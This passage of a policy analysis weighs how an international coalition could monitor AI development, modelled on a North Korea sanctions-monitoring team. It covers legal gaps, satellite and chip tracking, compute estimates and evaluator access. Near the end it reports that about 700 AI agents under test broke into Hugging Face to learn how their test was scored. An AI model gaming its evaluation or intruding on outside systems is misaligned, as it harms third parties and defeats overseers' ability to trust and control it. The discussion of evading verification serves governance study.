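The third report came almost eleven months after the second, which had followed the first within five. Japan was calling it "forthcoming" in April 2026, so it seems to have taken longer than planned. The simplest explanation is the new procedure of warning 35 governments and waiting for their replies, though the gap could also suggest that the coalition was losing energy. The Lao letter arrived in July, and the team's information on other countries' actions also runs to July, so the text was still changing then. Washington probably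 did not delay the report to please Kim, because it released the report in September, when Trump was trying to arrange a meeting.

Unlike the panel, the team has no fixed reporting dates. This gives governments time to reply, but it would also let the members stop publishing for a year or two without announcing it.

The team's membership has not changed since October 2024, even though the United States and South Korea have both changed presidents. Some of the cooperation began before the team existed and could outlast it. France, for example, sent a patrol aircraft to Japan in the autumn of 2026 to watch for illegal transfers between ships, its seventh such deployment since 2019.

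## Which rules and which states an AI monitoring coalition would need

The team can accuse Russia of a violation because the Security Council wrote the rules on North Korea and the 2024 veto left them in force. No Security Council resolution or treaty limits how capable companies or governments may make their AI models. A coalition that discovered a huge secret training run could publish its location and the number of chips, but it could not name a rule that the developer had broken.

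### The missing rule

This was still true at the start of December 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for "urgent international agreement" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In March Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, had concluded that international AI governance had so far failed because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation.

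In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Each government published its own version of these understandings. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred name for AI. The difference is probably only in vocabulary, but a monitor would want a single text both sides had accepted. Neither version requires anyone to limit anything. Public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain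 Unclear* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This sounds more like a promise to write a rule than an actual rule. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is one side's spoken account, and it concerns the military use of AI, not its development. On the day of the meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

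Some binding law on AI exists, but it deals with other things. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a model can be. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess those models' risks and report serious incidents. The Act probably doesn't cover a model that a laboratory uses only inside its own offices in California or Hangzhou.

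The North Korean case suggests that this gap will be much harder to fill than the one the panel left. All five permanent members voted for the sanctions between 2006 and 2017, and North Korea had no vote. The two countries that a limit on AI would affect most are permanent members, so either could veto the rule itself. An AI coalition could copy the eleven governments only if the great powers first agreed on a rule and fell out afterwards. Otherwise it would need a rule from another source.

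### A treaty among the members

A treaty would be the clearest substitute, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it would bind only the states that consented to it. If Britain, France and Japan agreed to cap the size of training runs, an American or Chinese laboratory could exceed the cap without violating the treaty. The coalition would mostly monitor its own members, whereas the sanctions team investigates outsiders.

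The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published one of the most detailed draft agreements in November 2025. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as many, so the ban would cover most of what the leading companies now do. Members would also register all but the smallest clusters of AI chips, let inspectors check how owners used them, and pool their intelligence about each other.

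Under MIRI's draft, members would normally respond to a breach first with measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack its data centres, even in countries that had never joined. This is meant to solve the problem of outsiders, but it fails legally because members of a treaty cannot give themselves rights over a state that refused to sign it. The UN Charter also allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, which the United States or China could veto. The eleven governments behind the team have not claimed a right to take such action against North Korea, even though the Council's rules bind it.

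Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a milder treaty in March 2025. Developers who used more than a set amount of compute (the computing power used to train a model) would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if it judged the risk unacceptable. The consequence of a breach is clearer and less alarming than in MIRI's text, but this treaty too would apply only to the countries that joined.

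### A political declaration

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would probably be a political declaration, meaning a public promise without legal force. He proposes four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
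- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The plan therefore includes some monitoring of companies, though Burnham did not say who would choose the experts. It includes no monitoring of governments and no consequences for a signatory that breaks its promise. The guardrails are also too vague for a monitor to apply. Analysts could use satellite images to show that tankers had exceeded North Korea's yearly oil limit, but nobody could show in the same way that a company had kept too little control over its models. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. A coalition could check compliance much more easily if those standards contained numbers and deadlines.

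The compact's main attraction is its possible reach, since all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the G20. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text, much as Russia and China could block decisions in the 1718 Committee. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make this quite likely. Britain's position is also a little awkward because, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it is seeking an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home.

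A weak declaration can still give monitors something to quote. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not a treaty, and dissidents in Moscow spent years documenting how their government broke the human rights promises in it.

A coalition can also hold countries to a standard they never accepted. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its recommendations are not a treaty either, yet it publishes lists of countries that fall short of them, including non-members such as North Korea, and banks treat those countries as risky. It can list a country without proving that anyone broke the law. An AI coalition could publish a similar list of countries or companies. The Task Force's lists work because banks everywhere need access to dollars and euros. The nearest equivalent in AI would be access to advanced chips and cloud computing.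 American companies control much of both, so countries and companies would have far less reason to fear an AI list that lacked American support.

### Companies' promises and the laws behind them

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

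Promises like these cover the work a safety monitor would care about most, and the companies that made them voluntarily can hardly call them a foreign imposition. But the promises apply only to those companies. A coalition could report that a signatory had skipped a promised audit, but it would have no breach to report if a Chinese developer that had promised nothing did the same. A few Chinese firms have made commitments, including Zhipu AI, which signed an international set at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

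A law can make a company's promise enforceable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine those that don't follow it. A coalition's finding that a developer broke its framework could therefore lead to a fine, much as the team's second report led to a criminal case in Pakistan.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development of the most advanced models. The law would let the government block risky training and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of all the current proposals,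 the waiting period comes closest to something a coalition could check, because it has a start date and an end date.

The evaluators would do most of the monitoring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes them as outsiders with the access of an employee, who would verify that a company kept its commitments and report incidents. He models them on bank supervisors who have desks inside the bank. Such access would produce far better evidence than the team has ever had from inside North Korea, but only about companies that accept the evaluators or that a government can compel to accept them.

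Amodei's company, Anthropic, would be subject to this law but might also gain from it if its rivals found it harder to comply. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. Even if Congress passed the whole plan, it would bind companies within American jurisdiction but not a laboratory in Beijing.

### Export controls on chips

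Of the candidate rules, American export controls on AI chips most resemble the sanctions the team now monitors. They are binding law and apply to particular products, so an investigator can check whether a given shipment reached a forbidden buyer. They bind exporters and, in many cases, foreign companies that handle American technology, though not China. A trader who smuggles chips into China may well break American law, but this would not show that the Chinese laboratory receiving them used them unsafely.

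They are also the rules of one country, which changes them when it likes. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips remained unresolved there. China voted for the sanctions on North Korea but never agreed to the chip rules. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A coalition that hunted for smuggled chips would help with the export controls, but China would probably see it as an arm of American trade policy, which would make coordination on safety harder.

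### Who could break which rule

One existing principle binds every state. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A coalition could argue that a government breaks this duty if it ignores clear warnings about a laboratory whose AI system then does serious damage abroad. No court has applied the principle to AI development, and it would be very hard to use before harm occurred. It might be useful after a disaster, if a government denied having known of the danger.

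| Possible rule | Who is bound | Could an outsider violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on North Korea, for comparison | All UN members | Yes |
| Treaty among the members | States that join | No |
| Political declaration | States that endorse it, politically but not legally | No, though others may criticise it |
| Companies' commitments | Companies that make them | No |
| National law | Companies within that country's jurisdiction | Only a foreign company that does business there |
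| American chip controls | Exporters and many foreign companies | A foreign company could, but China as a state could not |
| Duty not to let others use one's territory to harm other states | All states | In principle, but untested for AI |

The most practical choice is probably a declaration with a few measurable limits that each member then writes into its own law. Members could accuse each other of real violations. For everyone else they would need more careful wording, for instance that a company had trained a model above the size at which nine governments require an outside audit. That is weaker than "in breach of resolution 2397", but it is true, and readers would learn how the company differs from its competitors.

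This conclusion, like most conclusions about the coalition's membership, is an inference from the North Korean case, because nobody has yet set up an AI coalition of this kind.

### A coalition with the United States, watching China

The eleven governments behind the team could form this coalition quickly, since they already work together. American agencies would probably supply most of the intelligence, with help from allies that make chips and chipmaking machines. American AI companies might share what they know about Chinese rivals, much as security firms contributed information to the team's second report, though the AI companies would have a stronger commercial motive. The coalition would monitor Chinese developers, their data centres and their suppliers.

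Without a seat, China could not delete paragraphs from the coalition's reports, but it could still refuse access, ignore letters and punish smaller members through trade. Watterson's worry that members would go easy on Chinese firms applies even more strongly here, because the monitoring would be entirely about China.

The most effective obstruction might come from Washington. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and were trying to preserve a trade truce that CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes as fragile. An American president who wanted a trade deal could hold back a report, or only the intelligence for it. If the coalition, like the team, had no fixed reporting dates, the public would probably never find out.

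Outsiders would have good reasons to be sceptical of an AI coalition. The country providing most of the evidence would also be home to China's main competitors, whose laboratories would be doing much the same work. The sanctions team's members, by contrast, do not sell shells to Russia while condemning North Korea for doing so. Without a rule that applied equally to both countries, a report on a large Chinese training run would mostly show that China was catching up. Few Security Council members outside the sanctions team have praised it, even though it relies on rules the Council adopted. An AI coalition of this type should expect less support, particularly from the many countries that buy Chinese technology.

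China might also set up its own monitoring body in response. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split standards and disrupt the international supply chains on which AI depends. Each side would then publish an official report on the other's misconduct, and most governments would cite the one that supported their position.

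The United States could reduce these doubts by letting the coalition investigate American companies under the same rules and publish its findings. That would be a large concession from a government that opposes global regulation.

### A coalition of middle powers, watching both

In discussions of AI, the middle powers are countries such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada, which have money and expertise but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. They increasingly realise that they need to cooperate on AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). All of the team's eleven members except the United States could join a coalition of middle powers.

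Information would be the main difficulty. The governments have their own intelligence services, but Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States and could not normally publish American material without permission. Chatham House found in March that middle powers were struggling to close a widening gap in AI capacity. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which would help the less experienced members.

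They do have one advantage in hardware. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Japanese firms make other essential equipment, and South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips use. These governments could learn a lot from their own companies about where computing power was going, without asking Washington or Beijing.

Neither the United States nor China could veto a finding, but both could put pressure on coalition members over one. American companies let foreign institutes test their models largely by choice, and could stop. Washington could also share less intelligence, or raise the subject in talks about tariffs or troops. China could restrict trade. The AI companies would have less reason to help than Chainalysis or Upwork had, because the coalition would be investigating them rather than people who had robbed or deceived them.

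But if the coalition did publish criticism of an American company, outsiders would have more reason to believe it. Members that rely on American protection would be unlikely to risk a quarrel with Washington on weak evidence. Such criticism would also make the coalition harder to dismiss when it criticised a Chinese company. Beijing would still object, with some justification, that most of the members are American allies. Brazil, India or Singapore would therefore be a more valuable member than another European state, provided it could question drafts before publication.

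### A coalition that includes both

If the United States and China both joined, the coalition would resemble the old panel. Each would bring intelligence about the other and would have to open up some of its own laboratories. MIRI designed its draft for this arrangement, and the third step of Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", would move toward it. A finding signed by both American and Chinese experts would be the most believable, for the same reason that a panel finding against a Chinese trading company was.

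The panel's history also shows that if findings needed everyone's consent, each side could remove those that embarrassed it, or the two sides could trade removals. The coalition could avoid some of this by publishing findings that most of its experts supported, with any objections printed beside them. Russia would probably have disliked the panel's missile inspection just as much under such a rule, but it would have had to explain in writing why it disputed the evidence from the bolts.

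The United States and China are a long way from any of this. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that they expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the incident channel should let each side send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, EconoTimes reports. Each government would therefore report on itself, and no one would check whether it had failed to report an incident. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and if the two sides used it honestly for a few years, they might accept more.

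This coalition is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the Security Council is blocked. If the United States and China agreed on a rule and on joint monitoring, neither would veto them, and the Council might be able to act. A coalition outside the Council would then be necessary only if another permanent member, most likely Russia, refused. If the United States or China were blocking the Council, a coalition including both would not be possible.

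### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest existing group to such a coalition is the international network of AI safety institutes. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Seven of them also belong to the sanctions monitoring team, and the EU represents three more of the team's members, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, which leaves only New Zealand outside the network. Kenya and Singapore make the network's membership slightly wider than the team's, but China did not join.

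The institutes have technical staff, which a new coalition would need years to recruit, and some have tested unreleased models. But the network exists to improve methods of measurement, as the new name it took in December 2025 reflects, and it does not make accusations. If an institute began publishing violations, the companies could withdraw the access it relies on for its knowledge. Chan and Alden warn that new mechanisms for governing AI, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, may turn out hollow. Giving the network a monitoring role without the power to demand access could have that result.

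Keeping the two jobs apart would probably be better. The institutes could agree on how to measure a dangerous ability and publish their test results, and a separate group of governments could decide what to say about a company or country that exceeded a limit. The team already divides work roughly this way with the Open Source Centre, which publishes pictures of ships and largely leaves it to governments to accuse anyone of breaking a treaty.

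## What an AI monitoring coalition could see without inspections

The sanctions team works from satellite images, shipping and trade records, missile debris, company data and intelligence. An AI coalition could use all of these to find out who has a lot of computing power and where it is. It would learn much less about what developers do with it, which is what most safety rules would govern. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states can learn "the broad shape" of each other's activities from outside, such as their investments in computing and power. States cannot reliably learn from outside what the computers are calculating. Harack and colleagues think governments could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort, largely by installing monitoring hardware in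 each other's data centres.

### Data centres from above

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because its chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's analysts search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. They count the fans and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the site's IT power, the electrical capacity for its computing hardware. They also read building permits and company statements.

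Epoch AI thinks that 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, their cooling model's estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure, but they had tuned the model on those same figures, which makes the test easier to pass. They have also made bigger mistakes, once putting a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

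The method also works in China, but with more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 170 megawatts of IT power. The analysts judged which buildings were running by looking for coloured blurs on the spinning fans, vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. In November 2026 they lowered the estimate from 184 megawatts and recorded the change in a public list of revisions, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. A coalition should also publish any revisions to its estimates.

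The coalition could also buy commercial research. The firm SemiAnalysis tracks data centres partly by satellite but sells its model instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Readers could not check findings based on that model.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody is hiding, but a coalition that had located only half the world's capacity could hardly rule out a secret site.

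Small sites are the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure sites in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak speed of one H100, an older Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four sites below that size.

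That is a single test, and Epoch AI describes an exception. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

An owner could build underground or underwater, for instance. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether underwater sites could be big enough to train the most advanced models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that few companies know how to build such sites, so the owner would need accomplices who might talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because a determined state can evade them.

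### Chips, shipments and seized servers

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the special memory they need. Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners.

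Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unexplained. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since it would allow a secret site about as large as the biggest known ones.

Shipping records would help less than they did with North Korea, because chips, unlike shells, are small and valuable enough to send by air. Even with housing and cooling, 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in about a hundred 12-metre containers, which is less cargo than one of the Russian ammunition ships carried on an average voyage. Someone looking for smuggled chips would do better to search invoices, for example for a new trading company that orders thousands of servers but has no data centre.

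Seized servers are the closest AI equivalent to missile debris, because their maker may be able to match the serial numbers to a sale. Researchers can also test a released model, and if its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, they can see how large it is. They cannot tell from the weights whether the developer has a stronger model used only internally. Baker and colleagues warn that a forbidden model's effects on science, the economy or military power might not be evident until the model had done harm.

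### Cloud and electricity records

Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long. This would be the best company data a coalition could get, but customers pay for confidentiality, and Epoch AI says the arrangements at a given site are often secret. Firms that sell generators and cooling equipment may be more willing to talk about a large order from an unknown buyer.

Electricity companies could look for customers whose demand is high and nearly constant day and night. But cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 mining sites in the United States alone. A data center's owner can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce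 more.

Measurements of power draw may show whether a site is training models or serving customers, according to Baker and colleagues, but they are too coarse to show which model. A coalition would also need someone to provide the measurements, and a foreign electric utility is unlikely to do that against its government's wishes.

### Insiders and intelligence

Baker and colleagues propose six main methods of verification. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, so they need the owner's cooperation. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. National intelligence is the most likely of the six to work against a state that refuses to help.

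An insider could reveal things that satellite images can't show, such as whether a company skipped a safety test. Many people would be in a position to know. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a state could restrict a secret project to a few vetted people, and projects will need fewer people as AI does more of the research.

Readers of a coalition's reports would often have to trust an unnamed government, as readers of the sanctions team's reports do, because the coalition could not publish a stolen document or an engineer's account without putting the source at risk. Inspectors with a mandate also rely on tips from governments. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies.

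### From 946 megawatts to a training run

SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), it has 946 megawatts of IT power, which made it the largest operating AI site in September 2026. By November, a site in New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

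To estimate the number of chips from total power, an analyst needs to know how much power each chip uses. SpaceX's investor filing gives 210 megawatts for 110,000 chips of one type and 220 megawatts for 110,000 of a newer type, or 1.9 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, bringing the total to about 2.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI's estimates also imply that each chip can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, using the 8-bit arithmetic common in training.

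The calculation then needs three more assumptions:

- All the chips work on one training run.
- They run for 90 days without a break, or about 7.8 million seconds.
- They achieve 20 to 40 per cent of their peak speed, because chips in large runs spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. This range is a rough assumption, not a measurement from the site.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
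| IT power, within a factor of 1.4 | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Chips, at 2.2 kW each | 307,000 | 430,000 | 602,000 |
| Peak operations per second | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Operations in 90 days | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10²⁷ |

The middle estimate of 430,000 chips is close to the filing's total of at least 440,000. This is a weak check, because Epoch AI's figure of 946 megawatts comes largely from the filing. Its analysts got about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment alone, which would mean some 386,000 chips. That is still close, but for a secret site, analysts would have no filing to help them correct a wrong estimate.

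They would also have to guess the type of chip. The same power could run about 640,000 H100s, which would have less than 60 per cent of the computing capacity. The error could be larger in China. Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power but 7 per cent of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. An analyst who assumed American chips would put Horinger's capacity at about two and a half times the true figure.

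The errors hardly affect whether a site this large could break a limit. Among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the highest threshold for banning training runs is 10²⁷ operations, and even the low estimate is more than twice that. On the middle estimate, Colossus 2 could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft in less than half an hour.

Low limits are hard to monitor by satellite. With the same assumptions, about 220 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and no satellite analyst would notice a site that small. Analysts can usually find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would reach about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time. Satellite monitoring therefore suits a limit of roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations or more, unless the developer hides the site, spreads the work across several sites or runs a smaller site for longer.

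### What the calculation leaves unknown

The result is only what Colossus 2 could do if its owner devoted it to one model. A coalition that published it would still not know the following:

- **Whether the site trains models or serves them.** Epoch AI's figure is the power the site can draw, not what it draws on a given day, and the cooling looks much the same for both kinds of work.
- **Whose model it is.** Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users, without saying how much each one uses. A developer with a third of the chips could do about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days on the middle estimate.
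- **What safeguards the model has.** A developer that tests its models carefully and one that doesn't need the same chips and cooling.
- **Whether the run extends to other sites.** Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train a model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. Each site might then be below the limit while the whole run was far above it.

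A coalition that found a company had built a site capable of a forbidden run would still not know whether the run had happened. The team would be in a similar position if it had evidence that a ship had called at a North Korean port but no pictures of its cargo.

### Access by consent

Most of what outsiders know about safety inside AI companies comes from access the companies chose to give. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

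That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could have discovered the break-in by itself, but it could hardly have learned why the agents did it.

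OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of its own systems. It could remove any non-public information, and it let METR print only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text.

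METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgement in drafting and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions. Any coalition that depended on invitations would face the same pressure, and few would disclose it as openly.

Six days were enough to establish much of what happened, but not to explain it fully. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, including finding out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

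The incident strengthened the case for putting evaluators inside companies for longer. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it began much earlier in development. In September, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

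Anthropic gave such access to six METR staff in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI gave access to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, agreeing a separate scope with each. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

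The terms of OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators are fairly restrictive. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, and it may publicly explain the limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

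Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give evaluators "employee level" access, but the programme is apparently much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI narrowed its commitment within about two months, and the evaluators could do little except point this out.

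### Could a coalition get this access abroad?

In friendly countries, an AI monitoring coalition could probably learn what happens inside companies, at least indirectly, without placing its own people there. It could read what outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research published, ask which parts the company had redacted, and report companies that had let no evaluators in.

Arranging evaluations in China would be much harder. A Chinese developer that let in evaluators chosen by eleven American allies would be showing its methods to its competitors' governments, and Beijing would very likely forbid it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure. American companies and officials would have much the same objection to evaluators chosen by Beijing.

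People from neutral countries might be more acceptable, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The task could also be narrower. Apollo Research wants evaluators to test a developer's specific safety claims, and a Chinese company might let a Singaporean group check one such claim without giving it access to everything else.

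Access by consent also skews the results. A coalition would find the most faults in companies that let evaluators in, and a company that admitted nobody might appear to have none. The same could happen between countries, since the companies that now admit evaluators are American. To treat companies fairly, the coalition would have to list the access each one had given beside any findings about it.

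### Advance notice and printed replies

The sanctions team's practice of prenotification would be even more useful for AI, because a developer could supply information that satellite images don't show. If a coalition sent the owner of Colossus 2 its figures and assumptions before publishing them, the owner could correct the number of chips or explain that most of them were serving customers. The coalition could not check all of this, but it could publish the response and say which parts it had confirmed.

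Unlike the team, the coalition should also print flat denials, perhaps limited to a hundred words. It could let companies remove trade secrets from the text and include a statement, like METR's, on whether it thought the redactions left out anything important.

A notice can reveal secrets. If a host government received one with details of several companies, officials might pass those details to a favoured firm, so each company should see only the passages about itself. If a notice mentioned a fact that only a dozen engineers knew, their employer might identify the whistleblower. Detailed pictures of a site's power supply could help a saboteur, although Epoch AI already publishes satellite images of the best-known sites.

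It could also warn an evader. A developer could react even faster than North Korea did when it moved its IT workers within Laos. The operators of a 900-megawatt data centre can stop a training run or delete its records in minutes, though they can't move the data centre in six weeks, and a smuggler could drive away a container of servers overnight.

The coalition would therefore have to save its images and documents before writing to anyone. It could then give the owners of large, known sites several weeks to reply, and wait for customs officers to act before contacting a suspected smuggler. Long delays would be a problem because, Epoch AI reports, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site's capacity would almost triple in the eleven months between the team's second and third reports.
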